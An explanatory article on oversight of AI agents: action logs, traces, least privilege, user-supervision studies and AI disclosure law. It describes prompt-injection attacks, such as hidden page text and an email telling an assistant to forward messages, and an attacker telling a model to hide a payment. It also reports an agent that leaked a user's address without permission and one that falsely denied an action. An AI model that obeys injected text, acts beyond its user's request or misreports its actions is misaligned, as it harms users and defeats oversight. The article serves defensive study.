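# Transparency about AI actions and restricted access to sensitive features in virtual assistants

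## What a virtual assistant can do and how it comes to do the wrong thing

A virtual assistant is a product that takes requests in ordinary language and carries them out through apps, websites or devices. The term covers voice assistants on phones and smart speakers as well as newer products that companies sell as AI agents, which can send email, book travel, sign in to accounts and spend money. Developers rely on two broad safeguards to keep these products from doing damage. The first is transparency, which lets the user, and sometimes other people, see what the assistant is doing or has done. The second is restricted access to sensitive features, such as payments, messaging, door locks or health data, whose misuse could do serious or irreversible harm.

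### From fixed commands to unattended work

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, and Amazon followed with Alexa on its Echo speaker in late 2014. Both products turned speech into text and matched the text to one of the commands that engineers had already written, such as setting a timer, playing a song or switching off a light. Each command had a few blanks to fill in, like the length of the timer. If a request matched no command, the assistant replied with an apology. The early assistants were rather limited as a result, but their makers could list everything they were able to do.

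Large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text, did away with the list. Around 2023, developers began connecting these models to other software, so that a model's output could start a search or send a message. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own work instead of following a fixed script. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until it finishes the task or needs something from the user. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) contrasts a chatbot, which could help someone draft a reply to a colleague, with an agent, which can in principle receive the colleague's message, work out an answer and send it.

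That report covered the launch of Muse, Meta's personal agent, on September 8, 2026, at first only for adults in the US. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as offering help and ideas proactively. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. Some weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in October that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it daily. He added that more than a quarter of the engaged users who shopped through it had an average purchase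 of over $200, according to Сизов (2026) in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*.

OpenAI unveiled personal agents called dots at a developer conference on September 29, 2026 (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to its $20-a-month plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices, without being asked, that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. Dots keep working between conversations and, with permission, can fill in saved website logins (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI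 brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

### The path of one request

Suppose a user types "pay the plumber's invoice". The model at the centre of the assistant cannot pay it alone, because it can only produce text and has no direct connection to the user's mailbox or bank. Ordinary software called the harness carries messages between the model and everything else. The harness sends the model the user's sentence and a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it requires.

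The model's first output is a tool call, a short structured request to search the user's email for an invoice from a plumber. The harness checks that the user has granted permission for email, runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. The result is an invoice for $240, due on Friday, with the plumber's account number. The model then produces a second tool call, to the payment tool, with the payee, the amount and the account to draw on. If the harness allows the call, the payment service moves the money and returns a confirmation. The model then writes a message telling the user that the plumber has the money.

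Many tasks take more turns than this. Anthropic gives the example of an assistant filing expense receipts when the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap. The assistant does not have the company's expense policy, so it might stop and ask to fetch it from the shared drive. If the user agrees, it reads the policy, changes its plan and carries on.

There are several places along the path where people can see the plumber's payment coming, or where something can hold it back.

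| Point on the path | What people can see | What can limit or stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | A settings page with the connected accounts | The user leaves the bank account unconnected, or sets a spending limit |
| The model's plan | The steps the assistant intends to take | The user edits the plan or cancels it |
| The tool call reaches the harness | The exact payee and amount | The harness blocks the call, or holds it until the user approves |
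| The order reaches the payment service | An alert from the bank | The bank's own limits and fraud checks |
| After the payment | A receipt and the assistant's summary | A refund, if the payee or the bank agrees to one |

The last row is by far the weakest at stopping anything. *Use Grok Bot*, xAI's agent manual, warns users that an approval controls the proposed action and does not reverse completed work.

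A record's reliability also depends on which component produces it. The model often writes part of the trace, which is the running account of steps that an assistant displays, and part of the closing summary. The harness produces the action log by recording the tool calls that pass through it. If the model's summary gives the wrong amount, the log still has the right one.

A similar difference applies to rules. Anthropic uses the word "harness" for both the instructions a model works under and the guardrails around it, and one of its examples is a rule never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. A developer can put this rule in the text the model receives, where it works only as long as the model follows it. Or the developer can write it into the software that handles tool calls, which then blocks any unconfirmed submission regardless of what the model produces. The two versions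 may look identical to a user reading the settings page.

### Error, overreach and compromise

An error is a failed attempt to do what the user asked. An assistant asked to pay a plumber might find emails from two plumbers and pay the wrong one, pay last year's invoice again, or read $240 as $2,400. Voice assistants also made errors, mostly by mishearing, but the consequences were small because they could only carry out a fixed list of commands.

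Overreach happens when an assistant does something the user didn't ask for, without any attacker involved. For example, the plumber's email might mention a discounted annual service contract, and the assistant might pay the invoice and then sign the user up for the contract. TechSpot reports that Muse gave a user's home address, without permission, to a person on Facebook Marketplace and invited that person to come there. Perhaps the model did this because arranging a sale usually involves an address at some point. Better models do not necessarily overreach less. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized actions.

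There is no sharp line between error and overreach, because people seldom state the limits of a request. Anthropic treats many of these cases as a single problem of misread intent, and trains its models to pause in ambiguous situations instead of assuming. It reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more. These figures suggest that the training has some effect on how often Claude pauses, but they do not show whether it pauses at the right moments.

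An assistant is compromised when it acts for an attacker. This usually happens through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the assistant will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. For example, a person asks an assistant to summarise a pancake recipe from a website. At the bottom of the page, in white text on a white background, the site's owner has written that any AI system summarising the recipe must finish with a short poem about otters. The assistant adds the poem to its summary, although the person didn't ask for one.

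That example is harmless, but the same mechanism works when the hidden sentence concerns something important. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the assistant to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger. This can work because the user's request and the web page both reach the model as text, and a model that learned to follow instructions in text may follow the wrong ones. Under xAI's manual, text from an email or a web page does not count as the user's request. That rule is correct but hard to apply reliably. Anthropic combines training, monitoring and outside attack tests, and concedes that even together these are no guarantee. Attackers have also compromised assistants in real use.

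Some attacks don't fit the scheme neatly. A fraudster can send a forged plumber's invoice with a false account number but no hidden instruction. The assistant then does what its user asked but relies on a false document, as a human bookkeeper might. This is more than an ordinary error because there is an attacker, but a filter that looks for hidden instructions would not detect it.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

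Computer security used the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into misusing its authority long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

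The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy looked for the faulty code and could not find any. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong only when somebody else added the licence. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and refusing the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. In Hardy's analysis, the underlying fault was that the compiler, which he called a "confused deputy", ran on authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which it was using for a given write.

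Hardy proposed using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file wouldn't have one for it.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay by the security company Semgrep, applies the same analysis to AI agents. The analysis fits well because an assistant that reads a stranger's email has the user's authority over the mailbox, and perhaps the bank account, while the stranger supplies the instruction. The modern case is worse in one respect. Tymshare's compiler took a file name from its user at a known point in its code, whereas a model can take an instruction from any sentence in any document it reads, and no programmer wrote the step where it chooses a payee.

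The older principle of least privilege limits how much a confused deputy can do. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their account, this mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, and it also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. A licence covering only the statistics file would have protected Tymshare's billing data, but a user could still have named the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needs protection. Similarly, an assistant that can spend at most $240 cannot empty the account, though a hidden instruction might still make it send the $240 to the wrong person.

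To apply least privilege to an assistant, someone has to know what access the job needs. This is fairly easy for the plumber's invoice, which requires access to one email and one payment. The assistant with the expense receipts discovered only halfway through that it needed the company's policy, and a dot with a standing assignment to save its owner money has no obvious limit on the access it might need. For part of this work, OpenAI separates looking from acting. It says dots use read-only tools for background research that nobody requested, and these tools cannot send messages, alter connected apps or control a browser.

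### What disclosure and restriction can do

Disclosure depends on the user to act on it. A user who sees that the assistant is about to pay $2,400 can stop it, and one who finds out the next day can ask for the money back. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that the ChatGPT app now has an activity view where users can monitor, stop or redirect their dots. Disclosure is valuable against errors and overreach, which often only the user can recognize. But the user has to look, understand what is on the screen and react before the harm becomes permanent, and the selling point of dots and Muse is that they work while their owners do something else.

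Saltzer and Schroeder had a related doubt about systems that record a breach without preventing it, which they compared to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. The owner will see the damage, but only after the thief has read the papers. They added that on a computer a clever attacker can also erase the traces. This could happen with a compromised assistant, because an attacker who hides an instruction to redirect a payment can also instruct the model to leave the payment out of its summary. A log that the harness writes is safer, provided the assistant has no tool that can alter it.

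Restrictions work even if no one notices what the assistant is doing. If the harness has no permission to make payments, a payment call fails even while the user is asleep, whether the cause was a misread invoice, an assistant taking too much initiative, or an attacker. However, the harness then blocks payments the user would have wanted. Restrictions also do not prevent mistakes within the limits. With a $240 cap, the assistant can still pay $240 to the wrong plumber, and someone has to see the payment to correct it.

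## What users are shown about an assistant's actions, and what they notice

Users have several ways to stop an assistant's mistake, such as a payment to the wrong plumber, or at least find out about it. While the assistant works, they can often see a live view of the screen it is operating and a trace of its steps. Afterwards, they may get a notification, an action log and, for some actions, an undo control. Some of this information is more reliable than the rest, and user studies have found that people overlook much of what is on the screen, even when it is accurate.

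### The live view and the trace

A live view shows the browser or device that the assistant is operating as it works. The user sees the screen itself rather than a written description, so if the assistant has typed $2,400 into a payment form, the user sees $2,400. But a live view doesn't explain why the assistant is on that page, and the page disappears from view once the assistant moves to the next one.

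A trace gives users some of the missing information. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied the trace in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research assistant that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. The trace starts with the user's task and the assistant's plan. It then shows a line of text for each action, collapses each group of actions into a short summary, and ends with a "Final Answer". A second panel shows the live browser and screenshots that the software saves at regular intervals. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

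The model writes most of the text in a trace like this, while the browser panel comes straight from the web page, so the two can disagree. This happened in the first of the Microsoft group's three studies, in which twelve employees of a large technology firm ran several jobs at once. All of them were familiar with AI agents, but none had used Magentic-UI. One job was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and one participant decided to add garlic puffs and fries. According to the trace, the cart then held three items. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held two.

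The only failure in nine completed pizza orders was a missing side dish, which did no harm. The other tasks went worse. Participants and the assistant together got five of ten recipe lists wrong, mostly because the assistant had not scrolled down to the relevant part of the page. They also got ten of twelve answers wrong when working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of those runs, the assistant couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The assistant also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right time.

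Eight of the twelve participants said they would rather leave the assistant running and come back later, so a live view would not help them while they were away. Nine participants complained that the plans, reasoning and screenshots in the trace, which should have helped users catch up, were wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to distinct steps. Participants also did not always act on problems they noticed. One saw that the assistant was not on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust the answer anyway.

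In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested people who did watch an assistant work. A dark pattern is an interface design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. The researchers built 16 tasks on sample websites, each with a different dark pattern, and gave them to 22 people who did not know what the study was about. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser assistant, on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recorded video that showed the assistant's plan in one panel and its actions in the other. They could pause the video, let it run to signal approval, or skip ahead to signal disagreement.

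Supervision helped a lot against some of the designs. People working alone avoided a harmful default setting 33% of the time, compared with 80% for people supervising Operator. For trick questions, the rate rose from 45% to 82%. By Tang and colleagues' own figures, avoidance rose in ten of the 16 tasks, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two, although they write that supervision reduced the influence of dark patterns in 14. One of the two tasks where avoidance fell was forced registration, where a site requires an account before anyone can continue. The rate there dropped from 40% to 25%. Each rate is based on only about eleven people, so one person's decision can change it by about nine percentage points.

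It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the supervisors. The comparison was with people doing the tasks themselves, and Operator had avoided more dark patterns than any of the other five assistants in an earlier part of the research, so some of the gain may have come from Operator's own cautious behavior. The supervisors helped mostly by being ready to stop. They often ended a task when the assistant did something odd, like accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so escaped manipulations they had never identified. They lost nothing by stopping, since nobody in the study needed the goods. At home, a person who stops every odd-looking task will end up doing much of the work themselves.

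Watching the assistant also narrowed people's attention. Asked whether they had noticed any manipulation, people answered "no" 66% of the time when they supervised the assistant and 59% of the time when they worked alone. Several participants looked only at the product the assistant had picked. Eight said they switched between the two panels and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess at the assistant's reasons. One of them watched it buy a product and could only assume that it had picked the cheapest.

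### Why a model's own account is weaker evidence

The sentence "three items added to the cart" deserves more trust in the harness's log than in text written by the model, because a log entry does not depend on the model's predictions. A language model produces text that fits what is already in its input. After it has issued three instructions to add an item, it is likely to write that three items were added, whether or not the third instruction worked. This is one plausible explanation for the missing side dish.

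The model's account of its actions also tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misreads $240 on an invoice as $2,400, it will probably enter $2,400 in the payment and repeat it in the closing summary, with no sign that anything is wrong. The summary will then match the payment, so the user would need to check it against the invoice to find the error.

A model can also give a false account of its actions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action.

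The reasons a model gives for its actions are even weaker evidence. A bank can confirm that a payment went through, but no outside record can confirm why the model chose that payee. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a model's explanation may not match the process that led to its output. A trace can still reveal problems that the final result might conceal. Tang and colleagues found cases where an assistant's written reasoning showed awareness of a manipulation, such as an extra item in the shopping cart, but the assistant carried on because removing the item was not part of its task. It makes sense to use a trace as a source of leads and to check anything important against a record that the model did not write.

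Users can check the action log, but it may not show whether an action succeeded. When an assistant works through a browser, a tool call may be only a click at a certain spot on the page. A log of the pizza order might then accurately list three clicks without showing whether the restaurant's website had registered them. The user could find that out by checking the cart. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) contain a similar warning about Wallet, a feature that lets dots pay with a saved card. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before authorizing a purchase, but approval alone does not confirm the order, and OpenAI tells people to check the merchant's confirmation after checkout.

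### Notifications, logs and undo

A notification is a short message that the assistant has finished, failed or needs something. The harness can fill in a fixed template, such as "Payment of $240 sent", or pass on a sentence written by the model. Both look the same on a phone's lock screen, but the template is more reliable because its figures come from the tool call.

The main weakness of notifications is that somebody has to decide which events warrant one. An assistant makes many small choices that no one could list in advance, because they only come up while it is using a website. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking users about every choice would burden them too much, and they leave the right threshold to future research. Two of their participants wanted the assistant to collect its questions into one interruption. In the aquarium task, the assumption about residency would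 probably not have triggered a notification, because no tool had failed and no page had returned an error.

People often open an action log only after something has gone wrong, so each entry has to make sense to a reader who wasn't watching. Seven fields cover most of what that reader needs. The example below uses the plumber's invoice, with invented details.

| Field | What belongs in it | Example |
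|---|---|---|
| Time | When the harness passed on the call, and when the reply came | Thursday, 09:14:07; reply at 09:14:09 |
| Tool | The tool and the operation | Bank payments: send payment |
| Target | The person, account, file or device affected | Hill Plumbing, account ending 4471 |
| Data used | The inputs and where they came from | $240 and the account number, both from the invoice attached to Monday's email; drawn on the household account |
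| Authority | The permission, approval or standing rule that let the call through | The user's approval of this payee and amount at 09:13:52 |
| Result | The reply from the other service | Accepted, bank reference 88213 |
| Can it be undone? | Whether a reversal is possible, and who has to agree to it | Not by the assistant; the plumber can issue a refund |

The data field matters most if the invoice is forged, because the payment looks normal but the entry can be traced to the email that supplied the account number. The authority field helps to trace a confused deputy because it records the permission behind the payment. It distinguishes a payment the user approved fifteen seconds earlier from one made under a standing rule from last spring. If the user has forgotten that rule, seeing it in the log is a good reason to delete it.

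Tang and colleagues want records to also show what the assistant inspected, which options it considered, and which signs of manipulation it flagged or ignored. A harness can record which pages the assistant opened, but an account of what it considered can only come from the model. That account would have the weaknesses of any self-report, so it would be best to keep it separate from the harness's entries. A detailed log is also sensitive. If an assistant refills prescriptions, its log will gradually become a medical history. Storing a reference to each document instead of a copy reduces the exposure somewhat.

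Whether an undo control is possible depends largely on the tool. A calendar or document editor can keep the earlier version and restore it, but an email can't be taken back once somebody has read it, and a refund needs the seller's agreement. Undoing one action also leaves later ones in place. If an assistant books the wrong date and then messages the user's friends about it, cancelling the booking doesn't retract the messages. Four of the participants who ordered pizzas and priced aquarium tickets wanted to go further by returning to the faulty step, changing it and letting the assistant continue from there. This is feasible for research or a draft, where the earlier steps exist only on the assistant's own computer, but much harder once a step has reached a shop or another person.

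### What products offered by the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best overview of what companies provide. It covers 30 prominent general-purpose products: 12 chat assistants, 5 browser assistants and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own. For each product, seven experts filled in 45 fields of information from public documents, websites and demos, with a cutoff of December 31, 2025. They did not test how the products behaved. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

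Ten of the products gave detailed traces with the model's reasoning visible. Six showed summarized reasoning without details of the tool calls. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. These counts add up to 28, but they are not shares of one whole, because monitoring usage is not quite the same as displaying a trace. For many of the business platforms, the researchers could not tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

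Five products had a watch mode that let users follow critical actions as they happened. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the assistant. Another four, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, had no documented way to stop them, although they run on their own. Some business platforms had only a control that stopped every agent at once or withdrew the whole deployment. In Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, two of the five browser assistants, users could not easily step in during a task.

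These figures are about documentation, which can understate or overstate the control users have. A product may have a stop button that its manual doesn't mention, and a documented button may take effect too late to prevent anything. Still, an undocumented control is of little use to someone who needs it quickly.

The products have changed since then. Staufer and colleagues gave ChatGPT agent and the Atlas browser as examples of watch mode. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to other products because the agent is no longer available, and Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* reported the end of Atlas. Muse and dots arrived after the cutoff. Besides the activity view in the ChatGPT app, users can review a dot's work, change its direction and pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. That is a fairly complete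 set of controls by 2025 standards. The Index is therefore more useful as a baseline for judging newer products than as a description of what people use now.

### Checking finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' other two studies examined how well people can judge what an assistant has done while they were away. In the first, twelve employees, eight of whom had also taken part in the pizza study, judged whether finished answers from Magentic-UI were correct. The researchers had prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the assistant's steps, a written answer with clickable citations to screenshots, and a specification, which left out the steps and listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the assistant had made.

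| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each kind of summary had its own three questions, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the questions were. The participants' explanations are perhaps more informative than the percentages. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the assistant's process looked reasonable or logical. A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the assistant carried them out properly. The list of assumptions discouraged this judgment, and participants praised the assumptions and sometimes used them to find errors. But they also found the specification disconnected from what the assistant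 had done, and they went back to the original trace more often than with the other summaries.

The researchers then combined these ideas in a display that kept the full trace and added a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A requirement had a green tick if the assistant had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants from a large technology firm each judged four answers with the ordinary Magentic-UI display and four with the new one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

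Effect sizes are given in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large. When participants correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one (g = -0.65). The 95% confidence interval runs from -1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no gain in speed. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18), or from 35 to 37 right judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole improvement came from two correct answers that they no longer rejected.

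When participants accepted a wrong answer, they reported more confidence with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6 out of 7; g = 0.85). The interval for this effect, 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. If the effect is real, it is the most worrying result of the three studies, because people who feel sure have little reason to check again.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the green ticks may be partly to blame. They had marked a requirement as met whenever the trace contained a claim that it was, even a false one, so some of the model's errors appeared as reassuring ticks. This was realistic, since an automatic checklist could easily make the same mistake. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which defeats the purpose of having an assistant and may have reduced the difference between the displays.

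Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed 36 programmers through six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the task's automatic checks. In the remaining two the checks failed visibly and a comment pointed to the problem. The programmers knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Before handing in the code, they could read and edit it, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

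The programmers readily spotted the faults that a failed check exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect survived, the programmer rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower for failures than for successes, so it would have been almost useless as a warning. Time was a better indicator, since programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

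In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic test. When they missed a defect, the problem was usually what they chose to check. One task was to write code that adds up a customer's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 tasks with silent defects, programmers produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and did not recognize what it meant.

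A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Success rates also varied by task, from 8% to 75%, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Feedback had a clearer effect. The programmers saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may explain some of the increase.

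### From test rooms to households

OpenAI advertises dots that detect an unexpected increase in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or that rearrange the shifts at a volunteer event. Most people who use them for this will not be programmers or work at technology firms. Although the 22 people who supervised Operator were recruited through social media and word of mouth, all but one had a university degree.

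In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference, so people may not get better at supervision just by using assistants a lot. These results suggest that a typical household would do worse than the participants when checking takes technical knowledge. But much of what goes wrong at home can be noticed with knowledge people already have, such as who their plumber is or how old their children are. When Tang's participants shopped on their own and a website slipped an extra item into the cart, 70% noticed and corrected it.

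What counts as an error is also less definite in household tasks. A program either subtracts refunds or it does not, but whether one internet deal is better than another depends on whether the family minds a two-year contract. The Microsoft participants changed their minds partway through tasks, and one who received five of the six tuna recipes thought that was probably good enough. Some of what a study counts as a missed error would not bother anyone at home, and a user may object to a choice that a researcher would have marked as correct.

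The percentages from these studies do not transfer to household use, and it is hard to tell whether people pay more attention at home or in a study. The participants who judged finished answers had been told to do so and had nothing else to do for an hour. Several said that they would not go to such lengths in daily life, and one spoke of being able to "shut [their] brain off" when using these systems. But nobody in the studies stood to lose anything. One programmer said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check a serious one more. A participant in the dark patterns study refused to let an assistant do any shopping because it was their own money.

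The finding about confidence is more likely to hold up, because it appeared both with office workers judging web research and with programmers judging code, on different displays and with different kinds of error. If it also holds at home, a user's satisfaction after glancing at a trace doesn't show that the work is right, and a company would be wrong to count such glances as oversight.

The programming study also suggests a remedy that requires less effort from the user. People dealt well with faults that software had already exposed, but badly with those they had to find unaided. An assistant's harness could expose some faults with simple rules. For example, it could compare each payment with earlier ones to the same plumber and attach a warning when the new amount is ten times larger. Such a rule would miss an error in a first payment to a new plumber, and people would learn to ignore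 it if it raised too many false alarms, but it does not depend on anyone reading the trace.

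## Telling other people and websites that an assistant is acting

An assistant deals with people and businesses that did not choose to deal with one, such as the plumber it pays $240, the landlord it emails and the shop whose website it clicks through. They cannot open the assistant's trace or action log, so they usually find out that software is acting only if its maker or user arranges to tell them.

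### Calls that sounded human

In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, an extension of Google Assistant that phones businesses to book restaurant tables and haircuts. In the recordings, Duplex spoke in a synthetic voice with natural pauses and an occasional "um", and never said that it was automated. The crowd at Google's developer conference cheered, but many critics were troubled, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*. Google promised that Duplex would ship "with disclosure built in", but did not elaborate at the time. When reporters answered test calls that June, Duplex began by saying that the call was from Google's automated booking service and that Google was recording it.

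An opening like that lets the person who answers speak more simply, double-check the booking or hang up. Some people will hang up, so a company has a reason to leave the statement out if its competitors do. Google added it under public pressure, and lawmakers have since required similar statements in some situations.

### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems but did not change this date. They gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to meet a separate duty in the same article,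 which is to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can identify them as AI-generated.

The company does not have to disclose its use of AI if, given the circumstances, this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This exception would probably cover a phone menu with a robotic voice, but not Duplex as it sounded in the 2018 recordings.

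California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California only if the user intends both to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity and to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated online account where none, or almost none, of the actions are the result of a person. It defines "online" as on a public-facing website or app.

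Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to get a broken boiler repaired. The assistant writes to the landlord from the tenant's email address, signs with the tenant's name, reads the reply and agrees to a visit on Thursday.

In the EU, the obvious-AI exception would not help the assistant's provider, because the landlord could not tell from the email that software was involved. The harder question is whether the assistant is interacting "directly" with the landlord. If it only drafts the email and the tenant reads and sends it, the landlord is dealing with the tenant. If it answers the landlord on its own, the duty to disclose seems to apply. That duty would fall on the provider, because Article 50 assigns it to providers and the Act's obligations for those who use AI exclude personal, non-professional activity. The rule is new, and it is not clear which exchanges courts will count as direct.

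A landlord in California would probably get no protection. A private email does not appear on a public-facing website, the tenant presumably writes most of the messages from that account, and a repair request is neither a sale nor a vote. The landlord would come closer to protection if an assistant haggled over the rent in a rental site's public forum, from an account it ran alone. Even then, if everything the assistant wrote about the tenant's income was true, it would seem to be deceiving the landlord only about what it is.

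When an AI assistant sends a landlord a complaint for a tenant, Ana, the landlord has a practical reason to want to be told. If the message includes a line such as "Sent by Ana's AI assistant; Ana may not have read this", the landlord can phone Ana before sending an engineer to an empty flat, and knows that a company's software will process the reply. Ana may have a reason to leave the line out, because some landlords would take a complaint less seriously if they knew software had written it.

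### How a website can recognize an assistant

Every request to a website includes some technical information. The simplest item is the user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. The sender can put anything there, and browsers have long included names other than their own. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla employee, points out that Chrome's string also contains "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari". Browser makers add such names because many sites search the string and withhold features from browsers they do not recognize. Vivaldi, a browser built on the same open-source code as Chrome, mostly sends Chrome's exact string.

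An IP address, the numerical address from which a request arrives, is harder to fake because the website's response has to reach it. A company can publish the range of addresses its assistants use, and websites can check each request against that list. This works for an assistant that runs on the company's servers, but one that runs in a browser on the user's laptop sends requests from the user's home connection, so the address doesn't distinguish them from requests made by a person.

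A signed request, which follows the internet standard RFC 9421 for signing web messages, gives stronger evidence. The company creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other. Before sending a request, the company's software selects the parts to sign, such as the website's name, the page and the type of request. It writes them in a fixed order, normally with the time of signing, an expiry time and a label for the key, and uses the private key to compute a signature over that text. Two extra lines in the request list what the signature covers and give the signature itself.

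The website looks up the public key, rebuilds the same text from the request it received, and checks that the signature matches. If someone has changed a signed part, the check fails. The website should also reject expired signatures so that an eavesdropper can't copy an old request and send it again.

The standard lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign, so a valid signature may leave important parts unprotected. An order form travels in the body of a request, and the signature protects it only if the sender includes a digest, a short code computed from the body. Without one, the quantity or delivery address could change and the signature would still match. A signature also does not identify the user or prove that the user wanted the purchase. If a prompt injection leads an assistant to order the wrong thing, the company's software will sign that order like any other. A missing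 signature does not show whether a person or an assistant sent the request, because ordinary browsers do not sign their requests.

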